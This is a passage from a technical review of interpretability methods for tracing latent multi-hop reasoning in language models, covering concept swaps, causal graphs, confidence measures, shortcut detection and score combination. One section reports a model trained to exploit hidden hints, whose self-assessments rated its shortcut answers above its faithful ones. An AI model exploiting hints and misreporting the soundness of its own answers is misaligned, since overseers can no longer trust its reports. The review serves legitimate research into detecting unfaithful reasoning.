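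*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* tested a longer chain in 40 questions about pictures of national flags. The model had to identify the country, then its capital, then a fact about the capital. Intervening on the country alone could redirect the final answer, but intervening on the capital as well gave the researchers more control. This suggests that either the first intervention changed the capital only partly, or the country also affected the answer without going through the capital.

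### Effects inside and outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next asked whether the J-space is where the model uses intermediate concepts, or whether other parts of the activations would work equally well. They built a probe for each concept without using the J-lens, then split the probe's direction into a sum of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The sum typically explained 10–15% of the probe's variance.

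They then repeated the swaps on 90 two-hop prompts:

| Directions in the swap | Answer follows the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the concepts' names | 60% |
| The part of the probe inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space part held at its normal value | 6% |

The part inside the J-space had more than twice the effect of the part outside it, despite explaining much less of the variance. In the mediation test in the last row, holding the concept's J-space coordinates fixed ("clamping") removed 22 of the 28 percentage points of the outside part's effect. Most of that effect therefore seems to arise because later layers write the new concept back into the J-space.

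The same pattern appeared when the model had to think of something in a category and name it. Swapping the J-space part of a concept put the replacement among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the other part did so in 5%. With clamping, the 5% fell to zero.

Clamping here tests only a link between two representations of the same concept, such as China outside the J-space and China inside it. Researchers could test a link from China to Beijing in the same way, by clamping Beijing while swapping China.

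In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, except those for tokens the model was already likely to say next. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from near-perfect to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification was almost unchanged. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model wrote out its steps. These results suggest that unwritten reasoning depends on the J-space in general, but they cannot be used to identify which concepts are linked.

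### Swaps in other models

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* repeated the two-hop swaps on three open models. Qwen3.6-27B is a standard transformer. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times in a row, and Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers, which ran 16 times in these tests.

| Model | Correct without a swap | Answer follows the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63% | 52% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48% | 29% |
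| Huginn-0125 | 28% | 6% |

Qwen's 52% is close to the result for Haiku 4.5. Huginn's low rate is hard to interpret because a swap can hardly redirect reasoning that the model cannot do.

Ouro shows how a model can undo an intervention. In a larger set of 192 swaps on simpler questions, 38% succeeded when the researchers made the swap in loops 2, 3 and 4, but only 21% when they made it in loop 2 alone. When the swap in loop 2 alone failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. The later loops had apparently recomputed the original concept from the prompt.

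Ablation gave a similar result. Removing one concept's direction in loop 2 left all 42 correct answers unchanged, while removing ten directions left only six unchanged. A researcher who tried only the single-direction ablation might have concluded that the model did not use its J-space in that loop. An intervention that has no effect is therefore weak evidence against a link unless it also prevents the model from rebuilding the concept.

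### Causal Concept Graphs

Swaps test one proposed link at a time. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, from March 2026, tries to learn all the links among a set of concepts at once. The researchers recorded activations at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers, as it processed questions from three reasoning datasets. They averaged the activations over each question's tokens and trained a sparse autoencoder to represent each average with 13 active features out of 256.

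They kept the 64 features that were active most often and looked for a matrix W such that

C ≈ CW

Each row of C is a question and each column is a feature. The equation estimates each feature as a weighted sum of the others, and W_ij is the weight of the edge from feature i to feature j. Training penalises extra edges and also loops, in which a feature would indirectly cause itself. The final graphs contained about 6% of the possible edges.

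The Causal Fidelity Score tests whether well-connected features have large effects. The researchers set one such feature to zero, average the change in the features that its edges lead to, and divide by the same figure for a random feature. They cap each ratio at 10 and average the ratios over 20 pairs to get the score, where 1 is chance level.

| How the method chooses features | Causal Fidelity Score |
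|---|---|
| Connections in the learned graph | 5.654 |
| Simplified version of an earlier tracing method, ROME | 3.382 |
| Size of activation | 2.479 |
| Random choice | 1.032 |

The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. They tested only GPT-2 Medium, took features from a single layer, and assumed linear relations between features. They also simplified the baselines. Their version of ROME ranked features by how much their activations varied, instead of corrupting the input and restoring activations as ROME does.

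Many ratios reached the cap of 10 because the random features often had no outgoing edges and so had zero effect. The researchers therefore regard the score as a lower bound. But comparing against random features that do have outgoing edges could lower the score, since any positive effect is larger than zero.

A more serious problem is that the score comes from the fitted matrix, not from new runs of GPT-2. If an edge has a weight of 0.5 and the first feature has an activation of 4, removing that feature changes the estimate for the second by 2, whatever GPT-2 would do. The score therefore shows that features with strong connections in the graph have large effects according to the same graph. The finding mentioned earlier, that activation size is a poor guide to influence, also rests on this calculation.

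The edges also cannot represent steps within a single pass, because all the features come from the same layer. The graph may help researchers find features that vary together, but they would need to intervene on GPT-2 itself to show that one feature causes another.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

A direction can identify a concept accurately and still have little effect when researchers change it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a small change v into three factors:

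change in probability ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

J is the Jacobian from the activation to the output scores for this prompt, so Jv lists how much v changes each token's score. r has a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. σ_p and Corr_p are the standard deviation and correlation, with each token weighted by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the change affects the output. If v raises every token's score by the same amount, the standard deviation is zero and the probabilities stay the same.

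The second factor, responsiveness, equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the current total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when q is 50%, but about 0.1 when q is 1% or 99%, so a concept that is very unlikely or almost certain is hard to promote.

The third factor, alignment, measures whether the change raises the scores of the concept's tokens in particular. A negative value means the change suppresses those tokens.

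Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect of an intervention by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, the intervention could make the model less likely to express the concept.

One of their examples is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They added a direction for "green" at different positions and estimated its effect on the probability of "green" as the next word. The final position had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven positions earlier. The estimated effect was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the final position. The position with the most influence on the output is therefore not always the best place to test a concept.

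The direction that best promoted a concept also varied between prompts. The best directions for the same concept in two different prompts usually had a cosine similarity below 0.2. On average, a direction from one prompt kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. The J-lens uses the same direction for a concept in every prompt, so a swap may fail because the direction is wrong for that prompt, even if the model uses the concept.

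Responsiveness may be less of an obstacle to swaps. At strengths that kept the text reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already in the top 2.5%. In a vocabulary of 100,000, the top 2.5% is 2,500 tokens, which would probably include "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt.

Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to directions with high capacity. These detected concepts slightly less accurately than ordinary probes, with a median accuracy of 90.4% compared with 93.8%. But they were better at steering the model's output towards the concept, by a median of 17% to 118% depending on the model. Ordinary probes had evidently learned some directions that help identify a concept but have little effect on the output.

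These experiments measured whether a direction makes a model express the same concept, such as whether the "green" direction promotes the word "green". To apply the formula to the link from Texas to Austin, v would be the Texas direction and r would mark the token "Austin". The reductions might then differ in size, because the model would have to recall a fact as well as repeat a concept.

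## Final confidence, and answers reached by a shortcut

Final confidence is how strongly the model favours its answer at the output. Unlike order, strength and causal links, it does not describe the concepts inside the chain.

### Measures of final confidence

The simplest measure is the probability p of the answer after softmax, but near 100% it barely changes even when the logits change a lot. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama 2, gives the example of an answer whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. That is less than one percentage point, but the token's logit has to rise by 9.22 if all the others stay the same. Log probability, which Heimersheim and Nanda generally consider a good measure, rises by only 0.01. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), rise by the full 9.22.

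A second measure is the logit gap, the answer's logit minus the runner-up's. It equals log(p₁ / p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Austin" a probability of 60% on two prompts. On one, "Dallas" has 30%, so the gap is log 2, or about 0.7. On the other, no rival has more than 2%, so the gap is at least 3.4. The runner-up should be a different answer, since a gap between "Austin" and "austin" doesn't measure the model's confidence in the city.

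The third measure is the settling layer, the lowest layer from which the answer stays at the top of a lens's list through the final layer. If "Austin" first leads at layer 20, falls behind "Texas" at layer 22 and leads again from layer 24 onwards, the settling layer is 24. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) extends this definition to lower ranks. In one of its examples, the top token, "toy", settles at layer 44, the second, "ball", at layer 45 and the third, "ribbon", at layer 46. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) instead identifies when the whole distribution comes close to the final one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

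The answer has to stay top-ranked because tokens that rank first in early layers rarely stay there. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) read four older open models with the tuned lens. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options reached the top ranks by the middle of the model, but the model then kept switching between them. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) used the logit lens on six open models and found that tokens settled late in most of them.

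Settling layers from different lenses are not comparable. The tuned lens should usually give a lower settling layer than the logit lens because of how it is trained. The settling layer also depends on which token is measured. Gupta and colleagues found that when an answer had several tokens, as "New York City" does, the first became readable much later than the rest, so averaging over the tokens would make the answer appear to settle earlier than its first token does.

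Researchers have not agreed on the best measure of confidence, according to *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024). The choice matters less than it might seem for tracing a chain, because all three measures have the same limitation.

### Why confidence cannot rank chains

Suppose we have three candidate chains for the Dallas prompt: one through Texas, one through Oklahoma, and one straight from Dallas to Austin. In the experiments by Arora and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. This probability describes the whole run, so it is the same for all three chains, and adding it to each chain's score or multiplying each score by it doesn't change their ranking. The same is true of the logit gap and the settling layer.

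Some related numbers do differ between chains, but they measure other things. For example, the fall in the probability of "Austin" when Arora and colleagues turned off the "Dallas Texas" group is evidence about a causal link. If Texas first becomes readable at layer 26 and Austin settled at layer 24, that is evidence about order, subject to the problems that layer-order inversion raises.

Confidence can help us compare prompts, or discard runs in which the model had no settled answer. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* notes that most open models cannot abstain, so they produce a top token even when they are guessing. If a model gives "Austin" a probability of 6% and "Dallas" 5%, it barely has an answer for us to trace. But a model can be very confident in an answer it reached by a shortcut, so keeping only confident runs may raise the share of shortcuts among them.

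### Right answers without the intermediate concept

A model can learn a shortcut when a question's first entity and its answer often appear together in the training text. In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the example "The capital city of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". Plenty of text mentions the Eiffel Tower and Paris together, so the model can answer "Paris" without using the intermediate entity, France. The wording of the relation can also suggest an answer by itself.

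Biran and colleagues checked for shortcuts by removing parts of the question. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, point out that this does not control for the training data. A model might need the whole question to answer and still have memorised the two facts together.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the intermediate concept inside a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on examples it answered correctly. They scored each example by the concept's highest reciprocal rank in the logit lens across all layers (1 for first place, 0.1 for tenth). The scores fell into two groups, with 82% either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The English antonym was readable in nearly every case when the model had to give a word's antonym in Spanish, but the director was readable in almost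 none when it had to give the birth year of a film's director.

Accuracy was a poor guide to which kind of processing the model used, since it was only weakly related to the strength of the intermediate concept across tasks (r² = 0.22). The geometry of the model's token vectors was a better guide. Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted a simple mapping from each task's inputs straight to its answers, and the intermediate concept tended to be weaker on tasks where this mapping worked better (r² = 0.65). The model may therefore skip the intermediate step when its vectors place the answer in a predictable direction from the input.

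A missing logit-lens reading doesn't prove that the model skipped the director, because the lens may miss a name that takes several tokens. But Patchscopes gave similar results, so the pattern is less likely to come from the logit lens alone.

### The SOCRATES test

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) introduces SOCRATES, a dataset for measuring two-hop reasoning with as few shortcuts as possible. One example question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because the actress and the country often appear together, or because the United States is a common answer.

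The researchers excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. They also selected which relations and facts to use, and removed cases where a model might guess the answer or exploit a partial match. They then measured latent composability, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly without writing any steps, counting only questions where it knows both separate facts.

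The best models reached about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. An average over all questions would hide this difference. The models also formed a readable bridge entity more often on kinds of question with higher composability. This supports using lens readings to compare kinds of question, though it doesn't establish how a model reached any single answer.

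Newer models do better on questions with numerical bridges. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The templates combined loosely related facts and allowed many possible answers, so always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of the three-hop questions correctly.

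The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question as filler. Without the filler, Opus 4 scored 17% on two hops and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning and instead rejected any response that contained it, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its score. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 5%, because the questions differ from those in SOCRATES and the scores include questions whose separate facts the model may not have known. They still suggest that the 5% no longer describes the best models.

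Another way to exclude shortcuts is to teach a model facts that appear nowhere else. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. No training text could have linked the subject of such a question to its answer, so these successes are strong evidence of two-hop reasoning. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model may store facts from fine-tuning differently from facts that appeared throughout its original training.

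### The Attribute Rate Ratio

SOCRATES reduces shortcuts through its choice of questions, while Yang, Sun and colleagues tried to detect shortcuts from a model's activations. For each of eight open models, they sorted two-hop questions into two sets. The shortcut set contained questions that the model could still answer with part of the prompt masked. The latent-reasoning set contained questions that passed the shortcut checks, had a single answer, and for which the model named the bridge entity when it wrote out its reasoning.

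They first used attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity before softmax. In Llama 2 7B and 13B, they blocked the last token from attending to the subject over windows of seven or ten layers. In both sets, this reduced the answer's probability by 40–50% at the most sensitive layers, as did blocking all the other positions together. Blocking either relation alone did little. Both routes depended on information from the subject, though the critical layers came slightly earlier for shortcuts.

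The difference was in the logit lens output there. In a question that needs Peru as the bridge entity, the top tokens over "Machu Picchu" included "Peru". The top tokens over "Eiffel Tower" included "Seine" and "monument", and the paper's examples do not include "France".

To turn this into a score, the researchers collected Wikipedia passages about each entity and removed common words and word fragments, which left a list of related words. They then took the lens's top 1,000 tokens over the last word of the subject. An entity's attribute rate, AR, is the share of those tokens that appear in its list. The Attribute Rate Ratio compares the bridge entity b with the answer o:

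ARR(b, o) = log(AR(b) / AR(o))

A positive value means that the activation has more to do with the bridge entity than with the answer, which the method classifies as latent reasoning. It classifies zero or less as a shortcut. The researchers measure the ratio over a few consecutive layers around the point where the attribute rates level off. These are the average rates for Llama 2 7B, with the ratios calculated from them:

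| Questions | AR of the bridge entity | AR of the answer | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent reasoning | 58% | 38% | 0.42 |
| Shortcut | 5% | 35% | −1.95 |
| Latent reasoning, after training that encouraged shortcuts | 27% | 37% | −0.32 |

For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned the model on text in which the subject and answer occurred together more often. The bridge entity's rate fell by more than half while the answer's barely changed, as expected if the model had switched to a shortcut. In a separate test, the researchers lowered the scores of words related to the bridge entity at the subject. This reduced the probability of the answer in the latent-reasoning set, so the model seemed to use that information.

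Across the eight models, ARR classified 89–92% of the shortcut questions and 86–89% of the latent-reasoning questions correctly. It is less reliable for finding real two-hop reasoning than these figures suggest, because shortcuts were much more common. Llama 2 7B had 1,878 shortcut questions and 328 latent-reasoning ones. At the reported accuracies, ARR would correctly label about 288 questions as latent reasoning and mislabel about 182 shortcuts as latent reasoning, so only 61% of its latent-reasoning labels would be right.

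The accuracy also applies only to questions the researchers could sort, and more than half of the 4,728 questions for Llama 2 7B were in neither set. The labels are uncertain too, because a model that names France in its written reasoning may not have used France when it answered immediately, as Yang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge. ARR is probably more useful for comparing groups of questions than for determining how a model reached a single answer.

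### From memorised answers to two hops

Sorting the questions is easier when researchers control everything a model has learned. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts linking 2,000 entities, together with 273,600 two-hop questions. The model soon answered the two-hop questions it was trained on almost perfectly, but it needed much more training to answer questions that combined the same facts in new ways.

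In the logit lens readings, the answer had a substantial probability during memorisation before the bridge entity had clearly formed. After the model had begun to generalise, the bridge entity formed first, by layer 5, and the answer followed in the layers above. A model can therefore start with a shortcut and later learn to take both steps, and one could not detect the change from its correct answers to the training questions.

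The researchers also replaced the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, the model seldom gave the right answer after this replacement. The success rate rose along with accuracy on new questions, which suggests that the model had learned a representation of the entity that it could reuse in different contexts. This result strengthens the evidence from the lens, because an answer could appear early in the lens readings for other reasons.

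Even then, the model could not use a fact as the second hop if it had seen that fact only on its own. In single-fact questions, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to pass it to the output. Two-hop questions required the upper layers to look up the second fact, but they had never learned to look up these facts. Sharing weights between the lower and upper halves of the model largely solved the problem. Accuracy reached 97% when the second fact alone had been seen only on its own, and 84% when both facts had.

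Karmim and colleagues found a similar dependence on training in small models trained on ordinary language. The training text included biographies of 100,000 invented people, some of whom also appeared in text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. For people who appeared only in separate biographies, a GPT-2 model answered up to 97% of single-fact questions but only 1–2% of two-hop questions. For people who also appeared in the combined text, it answered up to 76% of two-hop questions that it had not seen in fine-tuning. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the extra text taught the model associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. If so, the model could use different routes to answer two questions that differ only in a name.

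Both studies used small models and artificial data. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether large models could get the exposure they need from related facts that occur near each other in long natural documents.

### Confidence that rises too early

You can't tell from the final probability whether a model memorised an answer or derived it, but the way the probability develops may help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, using models that write out their reasoning, so they measured confidence across the text rather than across the layers. After each written step, they measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible answers, then calculated the area under the curve. Suppose one response has confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and another has 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Both end at 0.9, but their averages are 0.9 and 0.53.

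In some tests, the prompt contained a hint that gave away the answer. The researchers counted a response as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. Confidence tended to be high from the start in shortcut responses, while in the others it grew as the reasoning went on.

They reported the AUROC, the chance that a random shortcut response gets a higher score than a random faithful one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, it was 0.78 on mathematics problems with an open hint, and 0.87 when the model had learned in training to exploit a hidden one. On code problems with an open hint, it was only 0.64. Asking the model whether its answer would pass did much worse with open hints, at 0.28 on mathematics and 0.14 on code. Because these values are well below 0.5, the model's own reports were misleading, usually giving faithful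 responses the higher score.

A model may also have high confidence early on just because the question is easy for it, as some of the MMLU questions in *Reasoning Theater* seemed to be for DeepSeek-R1.

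## Combining the scores

A chain can score high on some of the four measures (order, strength, causal links and final confidence) and low on others. A researcher comparing hundreds of chains may want a single number. No published formula appears to combine all four scores, so the formulas below are illustrations, not established methods.

Some published scores combine fewer things. *PiCSAR* (2025) chooses between pieces of written reasoning by adding two log probabilities:

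score(r, y) = log p(r | x) + log p(y | r, x)

Here x is the prompt, r is the written reasoning and y is the answer. This form follows from the rules of probability, so there are no weights to choose. The second term measures confidence in the answer given that reasoning, so it can differ between chains. But we cannot calculate these terms for a chain that the model never writes out. The three-factor formula from Shafran and Geva is also derived, and they found that capacity closely predicted how much an intervention changed the output. But the formula covers only the causal effect of a single direction.

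### Sums, geometric means and causal gates

Suppose we have put each score on a scale from 0 to 1, with o for order, s for strength, c for the causal link and p for final confidence. A weighted sum is

w₁o + w₂s + w₃c + w₄p

where the weights add up to 1. The geometric mean is (o × s × c × p)^(1/4). A causal gate rejects any chain whose causal score is below a threshold, whatever its other scores.

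The next table gives made-up scores for two candidate chains on the Dallas prompt. A lens might show "Houston" just because it is another large city in Texas.

| Chain | Order | Strength | Causal link | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, Texas, Austin | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Dallas, Houston, Austin | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Both intermediate concepts appear before Austin, so the order scores are equal. The confidence scores are equal because both chains describe the same run. Houston has the stronger reading, but changing it hardly affects the answer. The methods give these results:

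| Method | Texas chain | Houston chain |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Weighted sum, weights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.605 | 0.665 |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Causal gate with a threshold of 0.3 | Kept | Rejected |

The second set of weights puts Houston first, although the measurements are the same. In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much of one score offsets a loss in the other. With these weights, a gain of 0.1 in strength offsets a loss of 0.5 in the causal link. This makes little sense for a chain, because a strong reading for Houston is no substitute for evidence that the model used it.

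The geometric mean makes it harder for one high score to compensate for a low one, but it can be too sensitive to small scores. *TRACE* (2026), which evaluates AI research agents, shows that a geometric mean's sensitivity to one component grows without limit as that component approaches zero. If Houston's causal score fell from 0.05 to 0.01, perhaps because of measurement noise, its geometric mean would fall from 0.39 to 0.26. The same 0.04 drop in Texas's causal score would lower its mean by only about 0.01.

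The geometric mean and the minimum also penalize a weak reading as much as a failed causal test. A name that the lens reads badly could give the whole chain a low score, even if activation patching showed that the model used that person. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026), which is about finding the component that caused a system fault, compares a minimum with a sum of two scores. The minimum had the stronger theoretical guarantee, but the sum ranked the candidates better in practice.

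The causal gate avoids both problems by applying its strict rule only to the causal score. Researchers must still choose its threshold, but controls can guide them. For example, if swapping unrelated concepts produces causal scores of up to 0.2, the threshold should be higher than that. The gate can reject a true chain if an intervention uses the wrong direction or the model rebuilds the concept afterwards, so it is safer to call a rejected chain unsupported than false.

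### Sensitivity to weights and scales

Since the two chains have the same order and confidence scores, only the weights for strength and the causal link affect their ranking. The difference between their weighted sums is

0.65w₃ − 0.25w₂

Texas therefore comes first unless the weight for strength is more than 2.6 times the weight for the causal link. With a weighted geometric mean, the limit is about 4.9 times. The ratio in the second set of weights is 5, so even the weighted geometric mean would put Houston slightly ahead, by 0.549 to 0.546.

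Organisations that publish composite indices often check how much their results depend on the weights. For its fiscal advocacy index, the OECD scales each indicator from 0 to 1, takes a weighted sum, and then uses random simulations to test how much the scores change with other weights. For the two chains, we can calculate the effect of changing the weights exactly. If all sets of four weights that add up to 1 are equally likely, the Texas chain ranks first 72% of the time with the weighted sum and 83% of the time with the weighted geometric mean. These percentages measure how stable the ranking is, not how likely the Texas chain is to be true.

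The scale of each score also affects the ranking. Suppose we measure strength by reciprocal rank, and the lens ranks Houston first and Texas fourth. Their strengths are then 1 and 0.25, and with equal weights Houston scores 0.71 and Texas 0.69. A researcher who weights all four scores equally could therefore get either ranking, depending on how they measure strength.

### A real case with Texas at two positions

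In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found that strength and order can favour the wrong cell. They tested Gemma 3 4B on the Dallas prompt and similar questions about US states and other countries, and kept the 25 US questions and 30 world questions that it answered correctly. On the Dallas prompt, the J-lens ranked "Texas" second over "Dallas" at layer 21 and first over "is" at layer 25. The state also appeared before the capital over the last token in 92% of the US questions. A chain with "Texas" over "is" would therefore score highly on both strength and order.

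The researchers then swapped the state or country for another one. The table shows how often the model gave the capital of the replacement:

| Position of the swap | US states | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| City name | 92% | 98% |
| Last token | At most 8% | At most 22% |

On the Dallas prompt, replacing Texas with California at the last token, "is", made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues concluded that the model works out the capital from the copy of the state at the city name, not the copy at "is". A weighted sum with a large weight on strength could easily choose the wrong copy.

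Order was misleading in a different way for the world questions. At the last token, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or an earlier one in 77% of them. Many of these chains would therefore score poorly on order, even though swapping the country at the city name nearly always redirected the answer.

The swaps inserted the new concept at four times the strength of the old one, so they show that the city position can determine the answer, but not how much the original answer depended on it. The choice of direction may also have partly caused the failures at the last token. In the upper layers, the J-lens direction for a word becomes similar to the direction that makes the model output that word, which could explain why the model answered "California".

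### Fitting weights on models with a known mechanism

Researchers could fit the weights to examples of true and false chains instead of choosing them by hand. This requires models whose mechanism is known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes one way to build them. Researchers write a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr turns the program into a working model. The compiled model's weights don't resemble those of ordinary models, so a project called InterpBench trains a new transformer to do the same computation with more realistic weights.

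With a collection of these models, the fitting could work as follows:

1. List the true chains in each model, along with false chains that include values a probe can read but the program does not use.
2. Calculate the order, strength and causal scores of every chain.
3. Fit the weights in log(q / (1 − q)) = b + w₁o + w₂s + w₃c, where q is the estimated probability that a chain is true and b is a constant.
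4. Test the fitted weights on models that played no part in the fitting.

The formula omits confidence because it is the same for the true and false chains of a single run.

Similar programs can produce similar models, so a random split could make the test too easy. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which trains a system to locate circuits across many models, therefore keeps related cases together. It uses 25 cases for cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on some and checking on the others, and holds out another 16 for the final test.

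When the mechanism is known, researchers can also measure success better. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls faithfulness "a fuzzy and unbound metric" and includes a six-layer model with a known circuit so that researchers can measure precision and recall instead. If there are 16 true chains and a scoring rule accepts ten chains, eight of them true, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. Researchers should also compare the rule with one that uses only the causal score, and drop order and strength if they don't improve the results.

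Weights that pass this test might still not work on large language models. The models built from RASP programs run short algorithms and do not recall facts about states and capitals, so they may have few of the shortcuts and misleading associations that make chains in large language models hard to judge.

### Predicting whether a written step is correct

The closest thing to a published combined score is Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), a classifier that Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained to predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning is correct. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, they had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems in writing and built an attribution graph at the last token of each step.

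They then described each pruned graph with a list of numbers, including the activations of its features, the features' influence on the output, the edge weights, the number of active features at each layer, the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output, and the probability of the top token. The list covers strength, links and confidence. The layer counts and path lengths relate only loosely to order, because they don't show which concept came before which.

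The classifier combines these numbers using gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. The table gives the AUROC for telling incorrect steps from correct ones, with a column for each test task. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems.

| Trained on | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
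| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three tasks | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best of ten other methods | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

CRV beat all ten other methods when its training included the task it was tested on. It transferred poorly to new tasks, sometimes doing worse than guessing, so one set of weights may not work for every task.

Despite its high AUROC on arithmetic, the classifier also raises many false alarms. When set to catch 95% of the errors, it flagged 37% of the correct steps. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, so about 97% of its flags would be false alarms.

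Zhao and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the same numbers. It scored 0.76 on Boolean logic, 0.90 on arithmetic and 0.74 on GSM8K, slightly better than gradient boosting on two of the three tasks. A weighted sum can therefore work quite well if the weights come from data similar to the test data.

On arithmetic, the researchers removed one group of numbers at a time. Removing the activation and influence scores lowered the AUROC the most, from 0.92 to 0.88. Removing the feature counts and output confidence lowered it to 0.90, and removing the measures of the graph's shape lowered it to 0.91. Output confidence can help here because the classifier compares different steps, not different chains for the same step.

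In one case, the researchers used the classifier to find the cause of an error. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the remaining 7. The researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then added 14 and 7 before multiplying and reached the right answer, 147. This shows that the feature contributed to that error, but the researchers describe the result as a proof of concept, not a general remedy.

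The labels are less certain for GSM8K than for the other tasks. For Boolean logic and arithmetic, the researchers kept a label only if a language model and a program agreed on it, but for GSM8K they relied on the language model alone. In a check on about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, that model agreed with people 84.1% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.26. People agreed with each other 87.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. Kappa can be low when one label is rare, as errors were here, but the labels still seem somewhat noisy.

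CRV learns to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, so its score doesn't measure whether a proposed chain is faithful. A model can get a step right by taking a shortcut instead of following the proposed chain, and a faithful chain can end in a wrong answer. For example, a model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then wrongly recall Houston as the state's capital. The chain from Dallas to Texas to Houston would still be faithful to that model's computation.

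Other graph classifiers predict related properties. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses similar measurements, including output probability, to predict whether generated code is correct. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) predicts whether an answer is "faithful", but this label applies to the answer, not to a chain of internal concepts. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) comes closer. It uses graphs for individual sentences to detect written reasoning that doesn't match the model's internal computation.

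### Language models as judges

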